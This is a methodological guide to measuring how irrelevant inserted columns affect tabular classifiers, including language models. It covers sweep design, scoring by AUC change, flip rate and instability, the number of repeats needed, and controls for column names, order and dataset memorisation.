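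| Does width matter if the information stays the same? | Random linear mixtures, at least as many as the original columns | A mixed table of the original width |
| Does the length of the input matter? | Exact duplicates of every column | The original table |
| Does the classifier rely on a link that disappears at test time? | A shortcut column | The same column with the link kept at test time |

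## Running the sweep and scoring it

After choosing a kind of column to insert, the experimenter mostly needs to keep everything else the same while adding more of them. Scoring takes more thought, because the average AUC may stay almost the same while many individual predictions change.

### The procedure in order

1. Split the table into training and test rows, and save the row numbers. In an eight-shot sweep, the same eight labelled rows serve at every width.
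2. Draw an ordered list of columns, long enough for the widest table, and insert the first m of them at each step. The table with ten inserted columns then contains all the columns of the table with five.
3. Save each widened table as a file, and train every classifier on the same files.
4. Score each classifier on the test rows at every width, including m = 0.
5. Save the predicted probability of every class for every test row, along with the row number, split, list, width and random seed.
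6. Repeat with new lists and new splits.

The ordered list in step 2 prevents chance differences between draws from affecting the comparison of neighbouring widths. If every width gets a fresh draw, the score may be lower at m = 10 than at m = 5 only because the second draw happened to contain a column that matches the labels. Garnelo and Czarnecki drew fresh mixtures at every width, which is tolerable when averaging over 31 datasets but would be risky with one or two.

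A drawback of nesting is that if the third column on a list happens to match the labels, it can lower every point from m = 3 onwards. A curve from one list therefore tends to look smoother than the evidence warrants, and only repeating the sweep with new lists shows how much of its shape is due to chance.

Giving every classifier the same files matters most when there are few labelled rows, because chance matches are then common. If one classifier got a list with a perfect match and another got a harmless list, the first would look worse because of its files.

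The sweep should use counts of inserted columns rather than percentages. Lee and colleagues' percentages add at most two columns to an eight-column table, but 6, 11, 17 and 22 to a table with 111. An average over tables "at 20%" would therefore combine results for two inserted columns in one table with results for 22 in another. Chance matches depend on the number of inserted columns, but the ratio still matters for some kinds of harm, because a random forest's odds of trying a useful column depend on the share of columns that are useful. A sensible compromise is to double the count at each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and report the ratio next to it.

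### Retuning or freezing the settings

Most classifiers have settings that training does not determine, such as tree depth or penalty strength. The experimenter can retune them at every width, or tune them once on the original table and keep them fixed.

Retuning the hyperparameters on the wide table measures the performance lost even when the model is adapted to the extra columns. Freezing them simulates a model already in use that gains columns without anyone revisiting its settings. Frozen settings usually make the drop look larger because they were chosen for the original table. For example, an L2 penalty that works well with 10 columns may be far too weak with 100. Either choice is defensible, but comparing a retuned classifier with a frozen one is not very informative.

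Some settings are rules based on the number of columns, so keeping the rule fixed as you add columns is different from keeping its original value fixed. Under the square-root rule, a random forest tries 3 columns at each split when there are 10, and 10 when there are 100. If two of the 100 columns are useful, keeping the value at 3 lowers the chance that a split tries at least one of them from 19% to 6%.

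With 24 repeats, four widths and 50 candidate settings, retuning for every repeat at every width takes 4,800 trainings, while tuning once and reusing the result takes 146. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on five deep-learning tasks. A hundred repeats took 1,070 hours with retuning and 21 hours without.

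Tuning only once for all the repeats also makes their average less reliable, because the luck of that tuning run affects every repeat and averaging can't remove it. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying everything else helps. When they varied only a network's initial weights, 100 repeats were at best about as informative as two fully independent ones. When they also varied the data split and the other random elements, 100 repeats were as informative as 2 to 100 independent ones, depending on the task. Most of their tasks involved images or text, so the figures for tables may be different.

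With very few labelled rows, retuning may not be worth doing. Han and colleagues tuned their conventional classifiers by two-fold or four-fold cross-validation, which at eight shots means judging each setting on only four or two patients at a time. This can easily pick a different setting at every width by chance, which adds noise to the curve. Either way, the test rows must not be used for tuning.

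### Scores for the curve

The change in AUC, P(m) − P(0), is the simplest score and belongs in every report. The experimenter should choose the width m before seeing the results. With six widths and a 5% test at each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26% if the tests were independent. Tests at nested widths are correlated, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

The slope of a straight line fitted through the points summarises all the widths as one number, the change in score per inserted column. The slope is misleading when the curve isn't straight. If the score falls three points with the first two columns and then levels off, a line fitted out to m = 100 will have a slope near zero.

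The area under the curve is a better summary when the curve bends. Lee and colleagues integrate the score from the original table to the widest one and divide by the range of severities, which gives the curve's average height. Because this average depends on the starting score, a classifier that starts higher can have the larger area even if it loses more. Subtracting the average height from P(0) gives the mean loss over the sweep, which is more useful for judging robustness.

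Lee and colleagues also report the score at the highest severity and a degradation threshold, which is the lowest tested severity at which the score has fallen by a set amount, such as 0.03. They express the threshold as a percentage of the highest severity tested and assign 100 if the score never falls that far. A classifier whose score first falls that far at the highest severity therefore gets the same 100 as one whose score never does. With four equally spaced severities, a single run can only produce a threshold of 25, 50, 75 or 100.

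To average over several tables, Garnelo and Czarnecki rescale accuracy:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − majority) / (best baseline − majority)

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, and "best baseline" is the accuracy of the best conventional classifier on the original table. Guessing the majority class scores 0 and matching the best baseline scores 1, though scores can fall below 0 or above 1. If 65% of patients are healthy and the best baseline reaches 77% accuracy, a classifier with 71% accuracy scores 6/12, or 0.5.

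Rescaling exaggerates small changes when the baseline barely beats guessing. In a bank table where 88% of customers decline the offer and the best baseline reaches 90%, losing one point of accuracy lowers the rescaled score by 0.5, compared with 0.08 in the table of patients. An average over both would mostly reflect the bank table, so it's better to leave out tables where the baseline's lead over guessing is this small, or show them separately.

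### Counting changed predictions

The flip rate at width m is the share of test rows whose predicted class differs from the prediction made on the original table. With two classes, every flip either breaks a correct prediction or repairs a wrong one. If b rows go from right to wrong and c rows from wrong to right, out of n test rows:

- flip rate = (b + c)/n
- change in accuracy = (c − b)/n

Accuracy therefore stays the same whenever b and c are equal, however many predictions flip. AUC can also stay the same while predictions flip. If wider tables lower every patient's risk score by 0.05, all the patients who scored between 0.50 and 0.55 flip to "healthy", but the ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUC.

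Some rows flip even without new columns, because many classifiers give slightly different results each time they train. Reusing the random seed doesn't solve this, because a neural network, for example, has more initial weights on a wider table, and the same seed fills them in differently. The experimenter should retrain each classifier on the original table with a second seed, count the flips, and report the count as a noise floor. The floor is zero for logistic regression, which has no random element once its settings are fixed.

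Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how much cancellation of this kind happens in language models. They put 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. For each question, they collected 20 answers without the extra text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different texts. They then computed the change in the probability of a correct answer for question i:

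Δᵢ = (average probability correct with the text) − (probability correct without it)

The instability score is the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 had the same accuracy, to the nearest tenth of a point, with and without the text. But its probability of answering correctly changed by 4.3 points on the average question and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected 10% of questions. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3 points of accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 53 points on the worst-affected 10%. Both sets of figures exclude estimated sampling noise. In general, most of the change came from the 10% of questions that gained most and the 10% that lost most.

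The same formulas work for a sweep if test rows replace questions and column lists replace texts. The effect sizes probably don't carry over, because made-up words leave the question intact, while an inserted column also changes the labelled rows the classifier learns from.

The correction for noise is worth copying. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the text. With twenty answers in each condition, the two accuracies will still differ by about 13 points on average, so |Δᵢ| will indicate instability where there is none. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance difference by repeatedly drawing both groups from the answers given without the text, and subtracted it from the observed score. The worst tail needs even more care, because selecting the rows with the largest drops favors rows whose drops were inflated by chance. In a second analysis,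 Zhang and colleagues ranked questions using one set of answers and measured the drop using another. A sweep can do the same by ranking rows with half of the column lists and measuring the drop with the other half.

They also found that the affected questions changed with the length of the text. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Between models, the changes had a mean correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro. If tables behave similarly, the patients who flip at m = 2 will often not be the ones who flip at m = 20, and one classifier's flips won't help predict another's. Saving every prediction at every width takes little storage and lets the experimenter check this.

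Saved predictions also let you break results down by subgroup. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* examines benchmarks where test data differ from training data. Models with higher accuracy on data like the training data usually did better on the test set as a whole, but they did worse on some subsets, a few of which made up more than half the test set. Similarly, a sweep's curve could be flat for all patients combined but steep for patients over 70.

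### Comparing one draw with another

The flip rate compares a widened table with the original. In the August 2026 version of *Table2Image*, Lee and colleagues instead compare two widened tables with each other, each with its own draw of the same number of random columns. If the two draws give test row i the class probabilities p and q, the pairwise instability is:

- 1, if the predicted class differs
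- ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|, summed over the classes c, if the predicted class is the same

Suppose a patient's probabilities of "sick" and "healthy" are (0.7, 0.3) with one draw and (0.6, 0.4) with another. Both predictions are "sick", so the score is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Another patient has (0.55, 0.45) and then (0.45, 0.55). The probabilities move by the same amount, but the prediction changes, so the score is 1.

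The jump makes sense if the prediction triggers an action. If a patient is treated under one draw and sent home under another, the decision has changed completely, however small the change in probability. But the jump also makes the measure depend heavily on how many rows sit near the boundary. A move from 0.501 to 0.499 scores 1, while a move from 0.99 to 0.51 scores 0.48. With two classes, no score can fall between 0.5 and 1. A classifier that gives well-calibrated probabilities near 0.5 for difficult patients can look less stable than an overconfident one that puts everyone near 0 or 1.

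Reporting the two parts of the instability separately easily avoids the problem. If a share f of rows changes class between draws, and the predicted probabilities of the remaining rows move by t on average, the instability is f + (1 − f)t. An instability of 0.11 could mean that 8% of predictions flipped and the rest moved by 0.03 on average, or that nothing flipped and every probability moved by 0.11. The two cases need different responses, because averaging several trained models may well remove the first kind of instability if the flipped rows were all close to the boundary.

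Lee and colleagues use three draws, which make three pairs, and average the measure over all test rows and pairs separately for each of three training seeds. They then average over the seeds, and finally over the severities. Because the draws in a pair share a training seed, most of the variation from training stays out of the score. Three draws seem to be enough for ranking classifiers on this measure, since five and ten draws gave the same ranking as three on five of their datasets.

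On narrow tables, though, a severity that adds no columns has zero instability if training is reproducible. Suppose instability is 0.12 at the other three severities. The trapezoid rule gives the first severity, which adds no columns, a weight of one sixth, so the average falls to 0.10.

A low instability score also doesn't mean that the inserted columns had no effect. If every draw makes the classifier predict "healthy" for everyone, the draws agree and the instability may be close to zero, but the flip rate against the original table is high. Zhang and colleagues' score, Δᵢ, can miss disagreement between draws. If the classifier gets a patient right with probability 0.6 on the original table, 0.9 under half of the lists and 0.3 under the other half, the average across lists is still 0.6. Δᵢ is therefore zero, even though the diagnosis depends on which list the experimenter drew. A sweep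 should report both a comparison with the original table and a comparison between draws.

### How many repeats

Han and colleagues report an average AUC of 78.12 for logistic regression on the heart table at eight shots, with a standard deviation of 10.59 over three repeats. The standard error of that average is 10.59/√3, or about 6 points. With only three repeats, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, from about 52 to beyond 100. That interval is too wide to determine whether a classifier lost three points.

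Repeats of a sweep vary because of the split into training and test rows, the draw of columns, and randomness in the model. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, resampling the data caused the most variance. A network's initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and tuning caused about as much as the initial weights.

The three sources call for repeats at different levels. With S splits, L lists for each split and R seeds for each list, the variance of the average change is approximately:

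σ²(split)/S + σ²(list)/(S·L) + σ²(seed)/(S·L·R)

Suppose the standard deviations are 4, 3 and 2 points, and computing time allows 20 runs at each width. Twenty splits with one list each give a standard error of 1.2 points, while four splits with five lists each give 2.2. One split with 20 lists gives 4.1, and adding more lists will hardly reduce it because every run shares the same split. Using a new split for every list therefore gives the most precise estimate of the average change. But separating the three sources of variation requires several lists on at least some splits and several seeds on some lists.

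Repeats that share a split or a task give less information than the same number of independent repeats. If k repeats have a correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent repeats. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tests how language models edit program files, ran 13 repeats of each task and found that this factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, and at 12.4 the 13 repeats gave about as much information as one.

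Random splits of a single table are not fully independent either, since they reuse the same patients. The standard error above therefore somewhat understates the uncertainty about results on new data. When several rows come from one patient, they should all go on the same side of the split, and the standard error should be computed with each patient as one unit. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

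Pairing greatly reduces the number of repeats needed. In each repeat, the original and widened tables use the same training and test rows, so an easy split raises both scores and its effect cancels in the difference. If each score has a standard deviation σ and the two scores have a correlation ρ, the difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). (Miller's worked example gives a one-third reduction in variance for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half.) For the heart table, the difference between two unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 15 points. With a correlation of 0.89, which is a guess, pairing would reduce that to 5.

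The number of repeats needed to detect a true change δ, with 80% power at the 5% level, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD of the paired change / δ)²

For a 3-point change with a standard deviation of 5, this gives 7.85 × (5/3)², or 22 repeats. A t-test needs about two more because it estimates the standard deviation from the same data. Without pairing, the same calculation gives 196 runs on original tables and another 196 on widened ones.

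*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* provides a check on the arithmetic. Its pilot found a paired effect of 0.119 with a standard deviation of 0.309. The formula above gives 53 pairs, and the paper's t-test calculation gives 55. The paper notes that its calculation treats every pair as independent, although many came from the same task.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against multiplying a sample-size calculator's single-group answer by 1 − ρ, a common mistake that leaves out the factor of 2 in the variance of a difference. For the heart table, this would give 11 repeats instead of 22.

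If the classifier's predictions on the same table vary from run to run, averaging several of them reduces the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging can make the smallest detectable difference several times smaller. But averaging doesn't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of split or column list.

The report should include a confidence interval, because a non-significant drop isn't evidence of a flat curve. With 24 repeats and a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval extends about 2.1 points either side of the average change. If that average were −0.5 points, the interval would exclude a loss of three points but not a loss of two.

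Bouthillier and colleagues suggest comparing two classifiers by counting how often one beats the other across paired repeats. They accept a classifier as better if a confidence interval for its share of wins lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. Eighteen wins in 24 repeats would qualify. In their simulations with 50 repeats, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, whereas requiring the average improvement to exceed a fixed threshold missed about 90%. In a sweep, the classifier that loses less AUC between the original and the widened table would win that repeat.

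### A complete sweep with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has a table with 10 columns and wants to know whether two classifiers, A and B, can tolerate irrelevant columns. The experimenter makes 24 splits, each with 200 test patients, half of them sick. Each split gets three ordered lists of 20 shuffled columns, and the sweep adds 0, 5, 10 or 20 columns from a list, in order. Each classifier's settings stay fixed throughout the sweep.

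Each classifier trains 24 times on the original tables and 216 times on widened ones. It then trains another 24 times on the original tables with a different seed, to provide the noise floor for flips. The experimenter averages the three lists within each split before computing standard errors, so the sample size is 24, not 72.

| Score (invented) | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC × 100 at m = 0, 5, 10, 20 | 84.0, 83.0, 82.5, 81.0 | 82.0, 80.0, 79.5, 79.0 |
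| Change at m = 20 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Slope per inserted column | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Average height of the curve | 82.4 | 79.8 |
| Mean loss over the sweep | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Accuracy at m = 0 and m = 20 | 77%, 74% | 75%, 72% |
| Rescaled accuracy at m = 0 and m = 20 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.73 |
| Right to wrong at m = 20, per 200 patients | 8 | 28 |
| Wrong to right at m = 20, per 200 patients | 2 | 22 |
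| Flip rate at m = 20 | 5% | 25% |
| Flip rate from changing the seed only | 2% | 4% |
| Pairwise instability at m = 20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Both classifiers lose 3.0 points of AUC. If the paired changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for each runs from −5.1 to −0.9, so the loss is probably real. The rescaled accuracies are calculated as if a third classifier had reached 80% on the original table, so A starts at (77 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.90.

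The slope and the mean loss rank the classifiers differently. A has the steeper slope because its score keeps falling up to the last step. B loses three points in total, but two of them go with the first five columns, so its mean loss is larger. A hospital that expects to add only a few columns should pay more attention to the early part of the curve.

A and B differ much more in flip rate than in any score based on AUC or accuracy. With 20 inserted columns, A changes its prediction for 10 of 200 patients and B for 50. Most of B's changes cancel out because 28 correct predictions become wrong and 22 wrong ones become right, for a net loss of six. A has the same net loss, with 8 correct predictions becoming wrong and 2 wrong ones becoming right. Changing the seed explains few of B's flips.

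We can split the pairwise instability in the same way. Between two lists, 4% of A's predictions change class and the rest move by 0.02 on average, which gives 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02 ≈ 0.06. For B, 22% change class and the rest move by 0.05 on average, which gives about 0.26.

B's flips may not matter much if the hospital only needs to know how many patients will fall ill. But if it uses the predictions to decide who gets further tests, the irrelevant columns would change the decision for one patient in four. Before rejecting B, the experimenter should look up the saved probabilities for the 50 patients. The hospital could send everyone near the boundary for a second opinion, which would help if most of the probabilities moved only from about 0.52 to 0.48, but not if they moved from 0.8 to 0.2.

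## Extra controls when the classifier is a language model

A random forest receives a new column as one more list of values, but a language model receives it as text, so adding the column also lengthens the prompt, shifts the position of the original columns, and puts a new name among the old ones. The new values may also look different from the original ones, such as −0.482197304511208 in a row where age is 54. If the score falls, any of these changes could be the cause.

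| What else changes | Control |
|---|---|
| Length | Exact duplicates of original columns, up to the same number of tokens |
| Position | The original table with its columns reordered |
| Names | The same values under neutral names |
| Number formatting | The same number of decimal places at every width, matched to the original columns |

Number formatting also affects prompt length. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o uses four tokens to write 0.1875: "0", ".", "187" and "5". At that rate, a number with 15 decimals takes about seven tokens and one with two decimals takes three. In an eight-shot prompt with one test row, 20 inserted columns add 180 values, which take about 1,260 tokens at 15 decimals or 540 when rounded to two.

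### Names, order and the noise floor

Liu and colleagues tested how much a language model's predictions change when only the presentation of the data changes. They simulated a numeric outcome as a weighted sum of ten independent columns plus a little noise, with 4,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows. They either put 10, 20 or 500 labelled rows in the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, or fine-tuned it on all 4,000 training rows. They scored predictions by mean absolute error. For normally distributed columns, the table gives the change in that error, in either direction, as a percentage of the original error.

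| Change to the presentation | 10 rows | 20 rows | 500 rows | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New column names | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 2.2% |
| New column order | 3.5% | 0.1% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 digits instead of 15 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| JSON instead of sentences | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 23.8% |
| Reversed rows (for fine-tuning, a new seed) | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The largest change in error, 82%, occurred with ten labelled rows and exponentially distributed columns, when the column names changed from "X0", "X1" to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on. The change could be a rise or a fall from the original error of 0.87, so the new error was either 1.59 or 0.16. An error of 0.16 from ten rows is very unlikely, since fine-tuning on 4,000 rows only reached 0.13. Predicting the training average every time gives an error of 1.59. So the new names, which were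 no more informative than the old ones, probably removed all the benefit of the ten examples.

With 20 rows and normal columns, reordering the columns changed the average error by less than 0.1%, but individual predictions changed significantly more than between two identical runs. A random forest was far less sensitive to column order, which changed its error by 0.01%, compared with 0.14% from changing its random seed.

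Instructions in the prompt don't reliably reduce the effect of row order. Reversing ten labelled rows raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48, and adding a sentence telling the model that the rows were in no particular order only lowered it to 1.26. With 500 rows, the same sentence increased the effect of reversing them.

Position may matter because of attention, the weight the model gives each part of the prompt when producing an answer. In Llama-3-8B, an open model, the first and last labelled rows got the most attention, as did the first and last columns within each row. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the columns, the first and last positions still got the most attention. This correlation doesn't prove that attention caused the errors, but it suggests that adding columns at the end of each row could reduce the influence of the column that used to be last, even if the model doesn't use the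 new ones.

TabPFN is steadier but not fully stable. It doesn't use column names, and its designers tried to make its predictions independent of row and column order. Across 100 simulated datasets, changes in order or rounding altered its error by 0.2% to 3.0% on average. Column order had the largest effect, which fell from 3.0% with 20 labelled rows to 0.75% with 4,000. Identical inputs gave identical predictions, so random variation between runs can't explain these differences.

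The language-model figures come from a single simulated training set for each type of column, and the sizes of the effects follow no clear pattern. These figures don't reliably predict how much added columns would affect another model on another table, so each sweep needs its own sensitivity measurement.

Column order and names must therefore either stay fixed throughout the sweep or vary at random between repeats. Fixing them is simpler, but the result then applies to only one arrangement. To randomise the order, the experimenter can shuffle the columns of the widest table for each repeat, then delete inserted columns to make the narrower tables. This keeps the original columns in the same relative order at every width. Scripts that name columns by position can change the names during the sweep, because inserting a column after "x3" turns the old "x4" into "x5" and renames every column after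 it.

The noise floor comes from an extra arm in which the model classifies the original table under several column orders. It also helps to run the same prompt twice. Suppose 2% of predictions flip between identical runs, 9% flip when the columns change order, and 11% flip when the experimenter inserts five columns at random positions. The inserted columns seem to have a large effect compared with the identical runs, but reordering alone would produce most of it. If the sweep randomises column order, P(0) should also be an average over several orders, because the published order may happen to suit the model.

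### Datasets the model already knows

Many popular test tables have been online for decades with their labels, so a language model may have memorised them during training. If it has memorised the diagnosis in a patient's row, it doesn't need to learn from the labelled examples, and inserted columns may not affect its answer. The curve would then look flat even if the same model would do badly on an unfamiliar table. Inserted columns may instead change the memorised text enough that the model can't retrieve the diagnosis. In both cases, the sweep no longer measures how the model learns from the examples.

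Garnelo and Czarnecki test for this by removing every row of one class from the labelled examples, then having the model classify the withheld rows. The score is the share of those rows it assigns to their true class. If a table has classes 0, 1 and 2 and the examples contain only 0 and 1, an ordinary classifier can never answer 2, so it scores zero. All eight conventional classifiers scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for iris and breast cancer, and to a large extent for wine and a table of banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped all four tables, and another four, including heart disease, because no conventional classifier could beat guessing on those.

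They conclude that any score above zero must come from prior knowledge of the dataset, but a model could also infer the missing class from the prompt. Their standard prompt specifies that labels are integers starting from 0 and explains what classes 0 and 1 mean. If every labelled example belongs to class 0 and the test rows look very different, a model could reasonably predict class 1 without having been trained on the table. This inference is easier for iris, wine, breast cancer and the banknote table because their classes are easy to separate. Running the same test on newly simulated data with equally distinct classes would help settle the question, since a high score there couldn't come from memorization.

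Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, use a two-stage check. They first test whether the model recognises the dataset. If it does, they ask it to fill in individual cells and compare its success rate with that of random guesses drawn from the same column. Qwen3-14B recognised datasets much more often than it could reproduce their contents. It recognised 11 of 24, but beat random guessing by more than five percentage points on only one of them. GPT-4o-mini got 53% of the cells right in Adult, the census table, compared with 38.5% for random guesses, which the researchers class as a likely leak.

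The safest choice is a table published after the model's training cutoff, or one that was never public. A lower score on new tables doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old ones, because the new ones may be harder. In the same study, TabPFN-3 Plus, a recent version of the tabular foundation model, also scored lower on the eight newer tables.

### Reading, precision and batch size

Garnelo and Czarnecki also tested three simple explanations for why Claude Opus 4.6 got worse as they widened tables with random mixtures.

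When a table is given as lines of text, the model may be unable to tell which value belongs to which column. One control tests this by adding the correct label as an extra column in both the training and test rows, among up to 60 others, so the model only has to find that column and copy it. The model scored at or near the maximum at most table widths, which rules out a basic inability to read the table. Prompt length alone is also an unlikely cause of poor performance, at least up to 63,000 tokens, the longest prompt tested. But copying one perfect column is much easier than combining weak evidence from several, so the result doesn't show that the model can do the harder task.

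This test adds only one run to any sweep. The experimenter runs the widest table with the answer included, and if the model can't find the answer, the prompt probably needs fixing.

Rounding every value to one, four or eight decimal places made almost no difference to the model's average score. This rules out long decimals as the main cause of the failure on wide tables, even though they take up many tokens and may be hard to compare. Rounding can still change many individual predictions without making them better or worse on average, so this result is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues, who saw changes in error of up to 6% after rounding from 15 digits to 10. The number of decimals should therefore stay the same throughout a sweep.

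A third possibility is that the model has too little computation for each answer when it labels many test rows at once. Garnelo and Czarnecki sent the same test rows in one call, in halves and in quarters. Smaller batches didn't help, as the average rescaled accuracy (guessing scores 0) was 0.422, 0.412 and 0.407. However, even a quarter of the smallest test set was seven or eight rows, so the experiment didn't test one row per call.

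Each prompt should contain the same number of test rows at every table width. Test rows that share a prompt can influence one another's answers, and a single bad response can spoil the answers for all of them. If the widest table only fits 20 test rows per prompt, prompts for the original table should also contain 20.

### Real names against neutral names

To find out how much a model relies on column names, the experimenter runs the sweep twice, once with names such as "age" and "blood pressure" and once with neutral ones such as "feature_001". The rows, values, column order and wording around them stay the same. The effect of the names on robustness is the difference between the two drops:

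[P(m) − P(0)] with real names − [P(m) − P(0)] with neutral names

Suppose the AUC (times 100) falls from 80 to 77 with real names and from 70 to 64 with neutral ones. The drops are 3 and 6 points, so the real names reduced the loss by three points. Comparing only the final scores, 77 and 64, would mix this effect with the ten-point advantage that the real names gave before the experimenter added any columns. An AUC that starts close to 50 has little room to fall, so a small drop under neutral names doesn't necessarily show robustness.

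The neutral names have to be uninformative rather than wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) cites published results for TabLLM on a table of credit applicants, where real names scored 0.09 higher than altered ones but 0.13 lower than a version with values only. The 0.09 gap may reflect harm from the altered names rather than help from the real ones. The values-only version isn't a clean reference either, because it also removes the sentence template around the values. The paper therefore recommends keeping the template and using identifiers such as "feature_001". GPT-4o-mini reacted strongly to "First_Variable" in place of "X0", so it is worth trying at least two sets of neutral names.

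Masking has its largest reported effect when the model has no labelled examples. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models without labelled examples on six fairly recent datasets. Masking lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was 20 points. But the study masked the class labels and the task description along with the column names, which left the models with almost no information about the task. On a two-class table of brain tumours, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 89% to 34%, well below the 50% expected from a coin flip. A model that can't know which class is "0" and which is "1" can easily swap them. The 20-point drop is therefore not an estimate of how much column names affect accuracy in an eight-shot sweep.

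Grushina and colleagues varied the column names and the task description separately. With no labelled examples, GPT-4o-mini had an average AUC of 0.625 with neither, 0.641 with only the description, 0.682 with only the names and 0.728 with both. The benefit of having both rather than neither fell from 0.103 with no examples to 0.062 with eight and 0.032 with 64. At 64 examples, GPT-4o-mini did better with neither than with only one of the two. Masking the names but leaving in a description of heart disease can therefore itself reduce performance, so a sweep should also include a version that masks both.

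They replace any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, on the grounds that one could reverse the predictions. This is unsuitable for a sweep, because a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 after inserting columns would look like no change.

Names seem to matter less with more data. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite built models from 250 training rows on eight datasets. Replacing the names of the dataset, columns, categories and classes raised the average error by only 1.1 percentage points, and the error fell on two datasets. The three studies used different models, tasks and scores, so the best evidence that examples can partly replace names is the narrowing gap within the study by Grushina and colleagues.

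Masking categories as well is sensible, because values like "husband" and "divorced" still reveal what a column called "feature_007" contains. Even then, masking doesn't protect against memorisation. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the missing iris and breast cancer labels after Garnelo and Czarnecki had replaced all column names with numbers, so if that was memory, the values alone were enough to trigger it. Qiu and colleagues also caution that a drop in performance after masking can't show that the model hadn't memorised the data.

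### A checklist before the first call

- Count the tokens in the widest prompt. At about eight tokens per value, the estimate used by Garnelo and Czarnecki, a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns needs 16 million tokens, far beyond the one-million-token limit of the Claude models they discuss. If the widest table doesn't fit, use fewer rows at every width and not just at that one.
- Decide how to score unusable answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki retried a call up to ten times if the answer was unreadable or had the wrong number of labels. If failures become more common as the table widens, leaving them out could hide part of the damage, so report the failure rate at every width and a second curve that counts failures as errors.
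- Check whether the model's interface gives the probability of each label. Reading these probabilities directly avoids unreadable answers and provides the scores needed for AUC. Grushina and colleagues found that this cost at most 0.013 of AUC with 64 examples for three of their four models, but 0.058 for the smallest.
- Keep the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, the same throughout. Garnelo and Czarnecki used the default of 1.0, at which repeated calls can give different answers. Liu and colleagues set it to 0 and still saw small differences between identical calls to GPT-4o-mini, so the noise floor is necessary in both cases.
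- Record the exact model version and the dates of the calls. Run the widths in random order, because if all the narrow tables go out on Monday and all the wide ones on Friday, an update in between could look like an effect of the inserted columns.
- Estimate the cost. Itemised input costs for the experiments by Garnelo and Czarnecki add up to $941 at $5 per million tokens, before output and development. For the invented hospital sweep, with 100 labelled rows per prompt and all 200 test patients in one call, the input would cost about $65, including one identical rerun and one reordered table per split. Sending one patient per call would repeat the labelled rows 200 times and raise that to about $4,400.

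## Results for tree ensembles, neural networks and tabular foundation models

In 2022, irrelevant columns hurt neural networks more than tree ensembles, and the first version of TabPFN was also sensitive to them. By 2026, newer versions of TabPFN lost almost no performance even when irrelevant columns outnumbered the original ones by seven to one, although TabDPT, another tabular foundation model, still lost noticeably more. The evidence on these newer models comes from regression tasks and synthetic classification tasks, so it is weaker for classification on real tables.

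### Trees and neural networks in 2022

Grinsztajn and colleagues ran two tests on 15 two-class tables with only numeric columns. The tables had between 5 and 54 columns, with a median of 11, and no training set had more than 10,000 rows. They compared tree ensembles with the FT-Transformer and a ResNet, which is an MLP with added connections that skip layers. They tuned each model by random search.

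In the first test, the gap between the ResNet and the other classifiers narrowed as more columns were removed, starting with those that a random forest ranked as least important.

If the accuracy gap between a tree ensemble and a neural network narrows as columns are removed, useless columns did not necessarily cause the gap. Suppose a tree ensemble gets 85% of rows right and a ResNet 80%. With every column removed, both can only guess, so the gap is zero whatever its original cause. Removing low-ranked columns usually removes some useful ones too, which moves every classifier towards guessing. Also, a column ranked low because a random forest barely uses it may still matter to a neural network.

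Grinsztajn and colleagues argue that two effects partly cancel in this test. Losing informative columns hurts every classifier, while losing uninformative ones helps, especially the ResNet. Their second test supports this reading. They kept the original columns and added columns of standard normal noise, unrelated to the label or to the other columns, and the gap widened. The FT-Transformer held up better than the ResNet, so neural networks are not all equally vulnerable to uninformative columns.

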